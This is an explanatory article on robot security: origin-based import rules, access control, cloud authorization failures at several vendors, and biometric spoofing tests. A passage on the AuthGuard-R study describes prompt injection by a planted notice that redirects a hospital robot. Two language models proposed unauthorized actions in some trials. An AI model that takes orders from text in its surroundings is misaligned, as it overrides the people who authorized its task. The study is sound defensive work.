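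The indirect effects on owners are probably larger than the direct ones. Most owners cannot write firmware for their robots, so they depend on the patches the maker is allowed to send. If a maker cannot redesign a robot around a discontinued part, its customers must rely on the remaining spares. Cooley advises companies to consider petitioning for a waiver when they expect a component to reach the end of its life.

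### The government's reasons

The determination gives two main reasons: dependence on foreign suppliers could disrupt the American economy and national security, and connected robots threaten critical infrastructure and personal safety. The agencies warn that attackers could alter a robot's data and physical behaviour through its network connection, and hostile parties could use that connection to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". Deseret News (2026) quotes a related concern about "high-fidelity sensors", which in a household robot can include cameras and microphones.

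According to Cooley's summary, the determination's reasons also include dependence on "unsecure over-the-air updates", meaning updates sent over a network. Whoever controls these updates can change a robot's behavior from another country. A supplier can also do harm by withholding updates, which leaves known weaknesses unfixed.

The agencies cite incidents including remote access to thousands of household robots, reportedly about 7,000. K&L Gates also lists a 2025 vulnerability that let an attacker take over a humanoid robot and look for others nearby, and a report of a possible preinstalled backdoor (a hidden means of access) in four-legged robots. The separate determination on power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, mentions a foreign manufacturer that remotely disabled inverters it had already sold.

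These incidents are good evidence that connected robots can be dangerous, but weaker evidence for a rule based on where a robot is made, because an American factory can also ship a robot with a badly protected update service. The backdoor and the disabled inverters support the rule better, since they concern what a manufacturer might do on purpose. Even so, Squire Patton Boggs points out that most of the evidence concerns China, while the listing applies to robots made in every foreign country.

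### Protectionism and the test of origin

The listing's own defenders lend some support to the charge of protectionism. The Foundation for American Innovation considers the listing primarily a security measure but also calls it "industrial policy" and welcomes a "protected commercial market" for American manufacturers. The demands for hiring and factory space in the conditional approval process also support the charge.

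The security concern may still be valid. The foundation argues that the United States has acted before foreign robots become as embedded in homes and factories as foreign equipment became in telephone networks. Replacing robots later would cost more, and component costs are easier to audit than the full software of every robot. The government also cites Chinese law on disclosing vulnerabilities, which is a concern even if a company's engineers are honest.

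More seriously, the origin test does not measure who controls the robot. According to Sidley, the test depends on where a robot is manufactured and what its components cost, not on where it was designed or where its software was written. A robot built in Texas from mostly American parts could fall outside the listing even if a company in Shenzhen supplied all its updates. Yet the listing would cover robots that an American company builds in Germany, even if the company signs every update in Boston. The Department of War asks about software and updates only when a maker applies for conditional approval, which the Texas robot would not need.

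Conditional approvals may narrow the rule in practice. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes the ban as formally neutral between countries but widely understood to target Chinese technology. Squire Patton Boggs cites a Reuters report that the government is expected to exempt many suppliers from other countries. Such exemptions would help makers in allied countries but leave them dependent on official discretion.

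### The danger of blocking patches

In DA 26-789, the FCC acknowledges that, without a waiver, its 2025 rule would prohibit security updates even for robots approved before the listing. It had already reached the same conclusion about drones. The rule took effect on 26 December 2025, but the drone waiver came on 21 January 2026, so for 26 days makers were barred from patching drones that the government had identified as a security risk. Routers and robots received waivers on the day they were listed.

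The first drone waiver covered only Class I changes and was to last until at least 1 January 2027. In May 2026 the FCC (2026) extended the drone and router waivers to 2029 and expanded them to cover Class II changes. The repeated waivers suggest that the ban on changes was too broad for products already in use.

The waivers also carry a risk. When the FCC adopted the 2025 rule, it quoted a warning from FDD, one of the commenters, that listed devices already in American networks "can still undergo firmware updates" and send data back to their manufacturers. The robot waiver keeps that channel open, and Class I updates generally reach robots without government review, so a hostile manufacturer could keep changing robots it has already sold. Banning updates, however, would leave a careless manufacturer's mistakes in place. The FCC has accepted the risk of sabotage so that these mistakes can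 be fixed, which seems reasonable for most owners, since ordinary software flaws are common and proven sabotage by a manufacturer is rare. As a result, the listing does little to protect anyone from robots already in the United States.

### Later changes and the 2029 date

The listing was unchanged at the end of October 2026, but related rules had changed. Since 13 October, the FCC has refused approval to some products that contain processing components from companies named on the Covered List, wherever the products are made. According to K&L Gates, it has also proposed cutting from 4,000 to 40 the number of foreign-produced robots that a company may import for research and development without approval.

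Under the 2025 rule, the FCC can also ban the import and sale of models it approved earlier, after a public comment period of at least 30 days. People who already own such a robot could keep using it. Pillsbury, another law firm, reports that the FCC has proposed such a ban for "military-grade" drones. The July notices don't propose one for robots.

Wiley reports that, as of late October, the FCC had not yet adopted permanent rules on changes to listed equipment. Until it does, if a warehouse buys an approved foreign-made robot in December 2026 and expects to run it for ten years, the robot's maker is assured permission to send patches for just over two of those years.

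## How a person or account proves it may change a robot

Anyone who wants to change a robot must pass its access checks, regardless of what the law allows. These checks may be on the robot's control cabinet, on its handheld controller, between its own programs and in the maker's cloud service. At each check, the system compares a credential with information it already holds and, if they match, gives access to a certain set of functions.

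In several of the failures that came to light in 2026, cloud services correctly identified an account or a vacuum cleaner, but then gave it access to unrelated robots.

### Physical access and key switches

On a factory arm, the first credential is often a metal key, which the operator turns in a switch to select the operating mode. The switch turns only if the key fits the pins in the lock. In automatic mode, the arm runs its program at full speed while people stay outside the fence. In manual mode, a technician can stand closer and teach the arm new positions, usually with the tool moving at no more than 250 millimetres per second.

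In manual mode, the technician must also hold an enabling switch, which stops the arm if they release it or squeeze it too hard. The switch is a safety device that works for anyone who holds it, so it does not verify the technician's identity.

A key needs no network and no battery, and everyone understands it. But if a site leaves the key in the switch, anyone who can reach the panel can use it.

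Physical access also exposes service ports, memory cards and circuit boards. Factories limit this access with fences and locked cabinets, but not every site has them. *SoK*, a survey of humanoid robot security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), calls humanoids "perimeter-less assets" because people in hospitals and public venues can walk right up to them. People can also walk right up to a delivery robot on a pavement.

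The buyer of a household robot can take it apart at leisure, which is reasonable because they own it and may want to repair it. This becomes dangerous when something inside that robot also gives access to other people's robots.

### Passwords and roles on the handheld controller

Technicians program most factory arms through a handheld device with a screen, called a teach pendant. Many mobile robots offer the same functions on a web page. The user enters a name and a password or PIN (some machines use a fingerprint, face or voice instead), and the controller compares the entry with a stored value. If they match, the software looks up the user's role and unlocks the functions assigned to that role.

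Karachristou and Clark's welding cell had two roles, operator and developer. A warehouse with several robots would probably want more:

| Role | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Start and stop deliveries, clear a blocked route | Change any setting |
| Maintenance technician | Test the scanner, read fault records | Change the speed cap or the protective zones |
| Integrator's engineer | Change routes, the speed cap and the zones | Add or remove users |
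| Account administrator | Add or remove users | Change the robot |

The table omits the emergency stop because anyone should be able to press it without logging in. The engineer's role includes both the speed cap and the protective zones because the two settings have to be compatible.

This division follows the principle of least privilege, which gives every person, account and program only the access its work requires, and only for as long as the work lasts. The principle limits what a thief can do with a stolen password, though it does not prevent the theft. Someone who steals the technician's login still cannot raise the speed cap, and the technician cannot change it by accident.

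Restricting access can leave a robot idle. If it stops at three in the morning and only an absent engineer may change the setting that would restart it, the site loses a night's work. Managers respond by sharing the engineer's password, and the roles no longer limit who can change the robot. A workable scheme needs a way to grant extra access quickly and withdraw it afterward. Some sites also require two people to approve the riskiest changes.

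Assigning roles does not protect a robot if everyone can log in as the administrator. An entry in the vulnerability directory GCVE (2020) concerns a hard-coded login on the control dashboard of mobile robots from Mobile Industrial Robots. The maker builds a hard-coded login into the product, and the owner may have no way to change it. If many machines have the same login, anyone who learns it from one can use it on the rest.

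### A robot dog without a login

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. According to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Spanish researchers found that anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in. They could then watch the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensors and send commands, including the emergency stop. The flaw affects version 5.5.0 of the controller app.

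The designers may have assumed that only authorized people would be on that network. The Wi-Fi's security then has to serve as the administrator's login. It is a poor substitute because there are no roles to limit access, so a person who needs the network for one purpose, such as viewing the cameras, also gets access to everything else.

As of 4 December 2026, no fix was publicly known. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, wrote in its advisory that "no solution has been reported at this time", as quoted in Modern Robotics. Ghost Robotics may have repaired some robots privately, but owners have no public version number to check for. Until they do, it is sensible to strictly control who can join the robot's network.

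### Certificates between a robot's own programs

Programs inside a robot also send each other commands. In a warehouse robot, one program might read the laser scanner, another plan the route and a third drive the wheels. Many robots connect such programs with ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which is a set of software libraries and tools rather than a conventional operating system. In ROS 2, each program is called a node, and nodes exchange messages on named channels called topics. The planning node might publish speeds on a topic that the wheel node reads.

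By default, ROS 2 does not require nodes to identify themselves. Any program that can reach the robot's network can publish a wheel speed, and the wheel node will treat that message like any other. Surve and colleagues list unauthorized control and manipulation of data among the risks of communication software based on ROS 2. Roughly a third of the publications they reviewed covered the security of ROS or of DDS, the messaging standard that most ROS 2 systems use.

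SROS2 is the set of tools that adds security to ROS 2. Before the robot starts work, its builder uses SROS2 to create a secret key, a certificate and a signed permissions file for each node or group of nodes. The check then runs as follows:

1. **Presentation.** When two nodes first make contact, each sends the other its certificate and permissions file, and proves that it holds the matching secret key.
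2. **Comparison.** Each node checks that an authority the robot trusts has signed both documents, and that both name the same identity.
3. **Permission.** The nodes may then use only the topics in their permissions files. The scanner node can publish distances, for example, but other nodes will not accept wheel speeds from it.

This applies least privilege to software. An intruder who takes over the scanner program can still send false distances but cannot drive the wheels directly.

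SROS2 protects a robot only if the builder turns it on and chooses its settings well. A node that lacks valid files will not start under the strict setting, but will start without protection under the permissive one. Permissions apply to whole topics, not to the values in the messages. A planning node that may publish speeds can publish 1.8 metres per second as easily as 1.2, so the speed cap needs a separate check.

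A second flaw in the Vision 60 shows what can happen without such protection. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-12991 Detail* (2026), a US government record, attributes it to a lack of cryptographic checks on messages between the operator and the robot. Someone on the local network could disconnect the operator, take over communication and stop the operator from regaining control. INCIBE rated the severity at 8.7 out of 10. Certificates at both ends would let a robot distinguish its operator's controller from an impostor's, whatever messaging software it uses.

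### The cloud account and the question of which robot

Most household robots, and a growing number of commercial ones, receive commands through the maker's cloud service. The owner logs in to an app, and the service issues a token, a temporary credential that the app sends with each later request. The robot has its own credential, often a certificate. During setup, the service links the owner's account to the robot's serial number. Setup commonly involves pressing a button on the robot or scanning a code on its case, so the service treats physical access to the robot as evidence of ownership.

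Suppose the owner now asks the app to change a no-go area. The cloud service should first check that the token is genuine and has not expired. It should then look up whether the account is linked to that robot and whether the link allows this kind of change. A guest account might be able to start the vacuum cleaner but not to redraw its map. The service should pass the command on only if all these checks succeed.

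If the service does not look up which robots an account may change, the identity check does not protect other customers' robots. Anyone can become a genuine customer by buying one robot, pass the check, and then change robots that belong to other people.

The link between a robot and an account also has to be updated when the robot changes owners. If a seller forgets to remove a used robot from their account, the lookup will work as designed but give control to the seller instead of the new owner.

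A mistake in a cloud service can affect every connected robot at once, whereas a lost key affects one site. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will concentrate on credentials, cloud services and update channels. Three cases from 2026 show why these are attractive targets, although the people known to have found the flaw in each case were researchers or customers, not criminals.

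### One token and 7,000 vacuum cleaners

The US government's reasons for restricting foreign-made robots include a case of remote access to thousands of household machines, reportedly Romo vacuum cleaners made by the Chinese company DJI. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his own Romo with a PlayStation controller. According to Fortune (2026), DJI's servers accepted the token for his one vacuum as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 of them in 24 countries.

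DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) attributes the bug to an authorization flaw in the cloud service. The flaw potentially exposed live camera and audio feeds, floor plans, and IP addresses that indicate roughly where a home is. Most of this exposure allows spying rather than modification, but the missing check should also control who may change a robot. DroneXL (2026) argues that DJI's encryption was fine but its permission model was broken. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages in transit, but it cannot help when the service delivers them to the wrong customer.

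DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, an undated statement, says the company found a "backend validation issue" during an internal review in late January, and that two independent researchers reported it afterwards. It says updates have fully resolved the problem without any action by owners. But PetaPixel's *Someone Remotely Accessed the Cameras in 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums* (2026) reports that DJI had earlier told the news site The Verge that it had fixed the flaws, and that Azdoufal then opened a live video feed from a Verge reviewer's Romo.

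DJI found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data, and it attributes the unusual activity "primarily" to researchers' testing. Its own records are the only way to check this. DroneDJ reports that DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his findings.

DJI's statement also lists three security certifications for the Romo, including one to ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected household products. If the Romo already had them in January, the assessments did not prevent a basic failure to check ownership. Buyers should be careful about treating such a certification as proof that a product's cloud service is sound.

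### Shark's certificates

A few months later, a researcher who uses the name tokay0 described a similar failure at the American company SharkNinja. Each Shark vacuum cleaner uses a certificate to identify itself to the Amazon cloud service that SharkNinja rents. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State explains that the certificate correctly authenticated whoever held that vacuum's secret key. The cloud service then failed to restrict the holder to that vacuum.

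As a result, someone who bought one vacuum and used physical access to extract the certificate could remotely send commands to other people's vacuums in the same Amazon region. The commands ran with full administrative rights, so they could change a robot's software as well as expose its camera feed, home map and Wi-Fi password.

Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that tokay0 saw 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one region over 24 hours, and that 673,816 of those devices replied to a probe. CyberInsider describes the devices that replied as apparently vulnerable. Tom's Hardware is rightly more cautious, since tokay0 took control only of vacuums he had bought himself. The larger number is a reasonable indication of how many robots the flaw might have reached, but nobody has shown that an attacker reached any of them.

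The repair, dated 20 July 2026, took place entirely in the cloud, so owners had nothing to install. In principle, such a repair narrows each certificate's permissions so that a vacuum can still use the same certificate to identify itself, but has access only to its own messages. SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability".

By tokay0's account, the company took 141 days to repair the flaw. He reported it on 1 March, received an acknowledgement on 12 March and heard on 3 July that the repair would be complete by 10 July. The company missed that date and completed the repair on 20 July, the same day he published, which suggests that publicity sped it up.

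CyberInsider adds that another Shark vacuum, running older firmware, had stricter permissions. The company may therefore have once had the right rule and lost it when it changed how it set up new devices. If so, testing permissions only when a product first goes on sale is not enough.

The Chinese company DJI and the American company SharkNinja made nearly the same mistake. This supports the objection that a robot's country of origin is a poor guide to its security.

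### Unitree's secret keys

Unitree, a Chinese maker of walking robots, stores a secret key as a credential for each G1 EDU, a version of its humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree's cloud service would release a robot's key to any valid Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. This flaw is different from the 2025 one that the US government cited.

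With that key and other flaws in the robot's software, a person within Bluetooth range could take over the computer that runs its movement. Modern Robotics adds that the same computer controls the cameras and speakers. The researcher, Olivier Laflamme, says a compromised G1 could pass the attack on to the next one in range, though he tested this only with two robots in one room.

Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published on 27 August. The check stopped the service from giving keys to strangers, but it could not revoke keys that people already had. In addition, one of the two flaws Laflamme reported does not depend on the cloud service. G1 EDU owners therefore needed new firmware too, unlike Shark owners.

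In late August, The Hacker News could not confirm which firmware version, if any, contained the fix. Modern Robotics later wrote that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack, but that Laflamme had not tested it. Owners should install it, though the fix is probable rather than proven.

### Counting disclosed flaws

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions*, by the security company VicOne, calls the group vendor-neutral, but VicOne helped to build the database and has a commercial interest in the subject.

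Modern Robotics gives figures from the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. An attacker could exploit the flaws in 167 of the 255 robot-specific records (65.5%) over a network, without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The group could confirm a repair for only 127 of the 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously endanger people's physical safety.

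These figures suggest that missing or weak checks are a common kind of robot flaw, but not that 65.5% of robots are open to attack. Each record counts once, whether it concerns a laboratory prototype or a vacuum cleaner in hundreds of thousands of homes. Researchers also tend to study robots they can afford and robots from makers that pay for reports. DJI says that more than 300 researchers have sent it reports over nearly a decade. A company that discourages such research could have fewer records even if its robots are less secure.

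A database that relies on CVE numbers, the standard public labels for known vulnerabilities, can miss a flaw that affects many robots. The Shark flaw had no CVE number when tokay0 published it, and by his account SharkNinja had questioned whether it needed one.

The figure for fixes may undercount repairs, because a record without confirmed evidence of a fix may describe a flaw that the maker repaired without announcing it. This may explain part of the gap with AI software, where anyone can see many of the repairs because much of the code is open source. Even a confirmed fix protects only those who have installed it.

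Even the recorded version number can be wrong. In September 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told owners of two Eufy robot vacuum cleaners to install version 1.6.4 or later. On 27 October it corrected this to 1.4.6 or later for the Omni C20 and 3.1.36 for the Omni X10 Pro, according to the Japanese news report *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An X10 Pro owner who relied on the original notice would have believed that a robot running any version between 1.6.4 and 3.1.36 was safe.

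The database also does not measure how often attacks happen. Surve and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid. But the small number of known attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare if few owners have the records needed to detect one.

Keeping lists of robot vulnerabilities has long been difficult. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) presented an earlier collection, meant partly to make manufacturers more willing to deal with flaws. The entry on the hard-coded MiR login came from that database.

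### Signed missions for robots that language models control

The checks described so far establish who sent a command. However, a robot that plans with a language model processes the user's instructions together with text from the camera, speech and retrieved documents, and it may treat any of them as an order. It could therefore follow a notice on the wall even when the user's login is valid.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a design for this problem. Its example is a hospital robot that must carry a medicine package from a pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice saying that the station has closed and packages should go to Station 103. The notice might be genuine, out of date or malicious. A safety check would approve a route to Station 103 that avoids collisions and stays within every speed limit, even though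 nobody with authority over the delivery has changed the destination.

In this design, authority comes only from a signed mission. Software turns the user's request into a structured list that specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, numerical limits on quantities such as speed, and an expiry time. The user confirms the list and signs it with a secret key. The language model can then propose any action, but a separate program, the authorization gate, compares each proposal with the list and rejects any that falls outside it.

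The gate also tracks where each piece of information came from. The model may use text from the camera to learn that a station has closed, but that text cannot replace the destination in the mission. If the delivery should go to Station 103 instead, the user has to sign an update. This is another application of least privilege, which the paper calls "least authority". Similarly, having a camera does not give a robot on a navigation task permission to record video.

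A second, independent gate checks whether the action is physically safe, and the robot moves only if the action passes both gates. Separating them makes sense because an action can pass one and fail the other. Driving to Station 103 is safe but unauthorized, while a correctly signed delivery becomes unsafe if someone steps into the robot's path. Emergency actions such as stopping have standing permission, so the robot can still stop when its mission has expired or the authorization gate has failed.

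The first test used eleven unauthorized actions that were designed to be physically safe. The safety gate alone let all eleven through. The two gates together stopped all eleven and accepted seven legitimate actions. The safety gate's result was inevitable because the actions were designed to be safe, so it illustrates the problem without showing how often it occurs.

They then tried to mislead two language models in 240 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorized action in 23 of its 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. The authorization gate rejected all 109 proposals. This total excludes trials in which the model itself ignored the false instruction. The large difference between the models is a good reason to put the check outside the model. Otherwise, an owner who replaced one model with the other would change the robot's security without meaning to.

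The results are promising but preliminary. The design has not yet been connected to a simulator or a robot running ROS 2, so the tests show that the gate makes correct decisions about proposed actions, but not that it works on a moving machine. Seven legitimate actions are also too few to show that the gate rarely obstructs normal work. A gate that wrongly rejected a third of legitimate actions would still accept seven in a row about 6% of the time.

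A signature guarantees that a mission is the one the user approved, but not that it was written correctly. In the tests, the authors meant a robot to return to its base only when its battery was low, but the mission did not include that condition. The gate accepted an unwanted return because the signed mission allowed it. After the authors added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

The design also depends on parts the gate cannot check, including the software that writes the mission and the system that estimates the robot's position. If the position estimate is off by a room, the robot can deliver to the wrong room even though the mission's signature is valid. Chepuri and Srivastava also exclude authorized operators who act maliciously from their security proofs. A site manager with a signing key could approve a mission at 1.8 metres per second, and the gate would let the robot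 carry it out.

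## Biometric checks and how spoofing is measured

A password, key or certificate shows only that someone holds it, and people share and steal all three. A biometric check measures the person, usually by fingerprint, face or voice. These traits are hard to share, so biometrics seem a good answer to the shared logins that undermine roles on many sites. Unlike a password check, which requires an exact match, a biometric check estimates how similar two measurements are, so somebody has to decide how much error to accept.

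### From enrolment to a decision

During enrolment, a sensor captures the technician's fingerprint, and software reduces the image to a template, a compact set of measurements such as the positions of points where ridges end or split. The system stores the template under the technician's name. Face and voice systems work similarly, but their templates are usually lists of numbers from a learned model.

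When the technician later asks for access, the sensor captures a new sample, and the software compares it with the stored template and calculates a similarity score. A finger never lands on the sensor in quite the same way twice, so the system accepts any score above a chosen threshold rather than requiring a perfect one.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a person and their own template that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. According to the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rules for logging in to government systems, designers usually prioritize a low false match rate because a genuine user who fails can try again or use another method.

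Those retries still take time. If 50 technicians each log in four times a shift, a false non-match rate of 5% produces about ten refusals per shift. A second try helps if the finger was badly placed, but it helps less if the finger is covered in grease.

### Fifty technicians and one stranger

Suppose the warehouse has enrolled those 50 technicians on a reader with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. If the reader first asks for a name or card, the software makes one comparison, and a stranger has a 0.01% chance of getting in. If it asks only for a finger, the software compares the stranger with all 50 templates. Assuming the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

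1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50 ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5% per attempt. With 500 technicians it would be about 4.9%. The trade news site Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* gives NIST's previous limit as 1 in 1,000, and at that rate the stranger would have a 4.9% chance with only 50 technicians.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because some people resemble each other. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that, in a US Department of Homeland Security test, the median system made about 11 times as many false matches between demographically similar people as between random pairs. If the stranger were demographically similar to all 50 technicians and the rate rose to 11 in 10,000, the chance of a false match would be about 5.4%. That test compared selfies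 with identity documents, so the ratio for fingerprints may be different. A site can avoid most of the problem by asking for a name or card first.

### When someone presents a fake

A false match rate measures how often a system wrongly matches strangers who make no effort to pass as someone else. In a presentation attack, often called spoofing, a person shows the sensor a fake or copied trait. Many systems therefore run a separate spoof detector. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing these detectors, defines two more error rates, which are easy to confuse with the first two.

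| Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| False match rate | Different people whom the system takes for the same person |
| False non-match rate | Genuine users who fail to match their own template |
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Attacks that the spoof detector takes for genuine |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Genuine users whom the spoof detector takes for attackers |

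An attack that gets past the detector must still match an enrolled person's template. Genuine technicians also have to pass both checks, so with a false non-match rate of 5% and a BPCER of 3%, the system would refuse about 8% of them if the errors were independent.

### Tests of face systems

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 spoof-detection algorithms from 45 developers. It used about 20,000 images and videos of attacks in nine categories and about 21,000 of genuine faces, all from archives the developers could not see. The evaluation measured how many attacks each algorithm missed when it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine images, and how many genuine images it flagged when it missed 1% of attacks.

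In the tests of impersonation with still images, the best algorithms missed none of the ordinary attacks with printed photos or screens. The best algorithm for silicone masks also missed none, but with only 207 images, its true miss rate could be as high as about 1.4%. Other attacks were much harder to detect. The best algorithm missed 13% of one type that NIST chose not to name, and reducing the misses to 1% meant flagging 20% of genuine images. No developer led in every category, and combining the scores of four good algorithms beat the best single algorithm in every impersonation category.

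Homeland Security tested complete systems in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only one of 12 passive systems, which judge an image without asking the user to do anything, met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. That system, from Paravision, had an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER below 0.5%. Three of the six active systems, which ask the user to do something, also met the standard for stopping attacks. One stopped every attack but refused about 6% of genuine users, slightly above the 5% limit. Another, from Idemia, took 23 seconds on average. A technician could accept that wait before a software update, but probably not every time a robot needs a blocked route cleared.

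Face matching is more mature than spoof detection. In another phase of the same test, 10 of 16 systems met every minimum standard for matching a selfie to a document, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some spoof detectors perform far worse than others, so a buyer needs results for the particular product. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes an earlier round in which one system had an error rate of 88% on screens and printouts, while the median was 2%.

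Results from a well-lit laboratory may not carry over to a warehouse aisle. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, photographed 634 volunteers with three models of phone and ran the images through nine commercial spoof detectors. The vendors had set the detectors to refuse 1% of genuine users, but on average the detectors refused 4% in office light, 8% when an app took the picture without help from staff, and 14% in dim light. One detector refused nobody in office light but 66% of people in dim light on one phone. Only one of the nine refused fewer than 3% of users on every phone in all conditions. The experiment included no attacks, so it does not show whether poor lighting also helps impostors.

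Ngan and colleagues tested physical objects in front of a camera. They excluded injection attacks, in which software replaces the camera's image with a false one, so their results are not evidence that a system can detect a synthetic face supplied this way. They also excluded detectors that use infrared light or depth sensors, which may do better than software that analyzes only an ordinary picture.

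Researchers have started to test physical and digital fakes together. The *UniAttackData Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) drew 137 teams and used 679,097 fake videos, covering 14 physical and 40 digital types of attack. NIST also runs a continuing test, *FATE MORPH*, of software that detects morphs, which are photos that blend two people's faces. It added results for another algorithm in January 2026. Morphs are a risk at enrolment because a blended photo may match both people. A site can largely avoid that risk by photographing its technicians in person.

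### Cloned voices

Voice checks have done badly against computer-made copies. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, set a speaker-recognition model to accept 0.01% of strangers, the same rate as the warehouse's fingerprint reader. When they tested it with clones of 50 Mandarin speakers, it accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the clones from the three speech-synthesis systems they used. The results show that a very low false match rate offers little protection against a deliberate copy. Although the abstract refers to commercial systems, the team tested a research model it had trained itself, so the figures do not describe a product on sale.

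Adding a fake-speech detector helps mainly when the fakes resemble those it was trained on. Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where it accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine voices. The detector that Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.83% on familiar types of fake and 24.84% on speech from eight unfamiliar systems. The second figure is imprecise because that test had only 326 recordings.

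The same pattern appeared in a much larger contest, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), in which 53 teams built detectors using speech from almost 2,000 people. Four of the leading detectors had equal error rates between 3.3% and 4.4% on the contest's own data. On five other collections, 19 of their 20 results were above 10%, and the worst was 26.6%.

The contest also showed how much a detector's decisions depend on the threshold. An equal error rate assumes the threshold can be chosen after seeing the answers, which no site can do. At the threshold the organizers had fixed in advance, the detector that best separated real from fake speech did no better than accepting or rejecting everything. Rescaling its scores with a simple formula greatly improved its decisions, but a customer who never tested the threshold might not have noticed the fault.

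### NIST's rules for using biometrics

NIST's 2025 guidelines permit biometrics only in a supporting role. They apply to US government systems and do not bind a private warehouse, but a buyer could reasonably use them as a specification.

| Subject | Rule | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Second factor | Use a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a security key | Required |
| False match rate | 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group | Required |
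| False non-match rate | Below 5% | Recommended |
| Spoof detection | For faces | Required |
| Spoof detection | For fingerprints and irises | Recommended |
| Successful impersonation in attack tests | Below 7% | Recommended |
| Voice | No use for authentication | Required |
| Alternative | Always offer a method without biometrics | Required |
| Place of comparison | On the user's device, where possible | Recommended |

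The 7% limit covers the whole system, so it applies to attacks that both get past the spoof detector and match the template. A system with good spoof detection may allow ten consecutive failed attempts before it imposes a delay. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 52%. Repeated attempts with the same fake are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it is still far too high for a reader that alone controls a robot's speed cap. This is much of the reason to require a second factor, such as the technician's security key, which makes the attack much harder.

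Another reason for caution, according to NIST, is that biometric traits are not secrets. People show their faces in public and leave fingerprints on whatever they touch. NIST also requires a deliberate action, such as pressing a button, because capturing a face does not prove that its owner meant to log in. This matters for robots because many carry cameras, and a technician should not approve a robot's pending software update just by walking past it.

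### Biometrics on working machines

Biometric checks already control who can use some comparable machines. Nurses in many hospitals can open medication cabinets with a fingerprint, and drivers can start some cars, such as the Genesis GV60, the same way. A robot could also require a new biometric check before anyone changes its software or safety settings.

A robot can also benefit from a biometric check without its own fingerprint sensor. The technician unlocks a phone or security key with a fingerprint, and that device uses its secret key to identify itself to the robot, as a laptop with a certificate does. The robot's software never receives the fingerprint.

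The cloud failures at DJI, SharkNinja and Unitree were failures of authorization, so better identification would not have prevented them. A fingerprint check also cannot show whether a genuine technician has bad intentions.

### Gloves, grease and stolen fingerprints

Many people repair robots in conditions where biometrics work poorly. Ordinary fingerprint readers need bare skin, and the image can be spoiled by grease, cuts or worn ridges. A technician in a cold store or food plant may have good reason to keep gloves on. Face recognition avoids this problem but has trouble with masks, welding helmets and, as Howard and colleagues found, dim light.

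A hardware token is often simpler. A technician can tap a card or press a button on a security key while wearing gloves, and enter a PIN if the job needs a second factor. The token can be lost or lent, but the site can cancel it and issue another. If the site also keeps a fingerprint reader, a backup method lets the technician finish the job when the reader fails. The backup has to be about as secure as the reader, or an intruder will use it instead.

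A stolen biometric is harder to remedy than a stolen password because the technician cannot change it. Some systems transform each template so that the site can cancel it and make a different one from the same finger. NIST says that such protection has limited availability. It also does not help if someone has copied the finger itself.

Matching on the user's own device removes most of this risk. The template stays in the technician's phone or security key, so an intruder who copies the robot's memory or the site's server finds no fingerprint data. A stolen copy of the fingerprint is also little use without the device. If the technician loses the device, the site cancels the key stored on it, and the technician can use the same finger with a replacement device.

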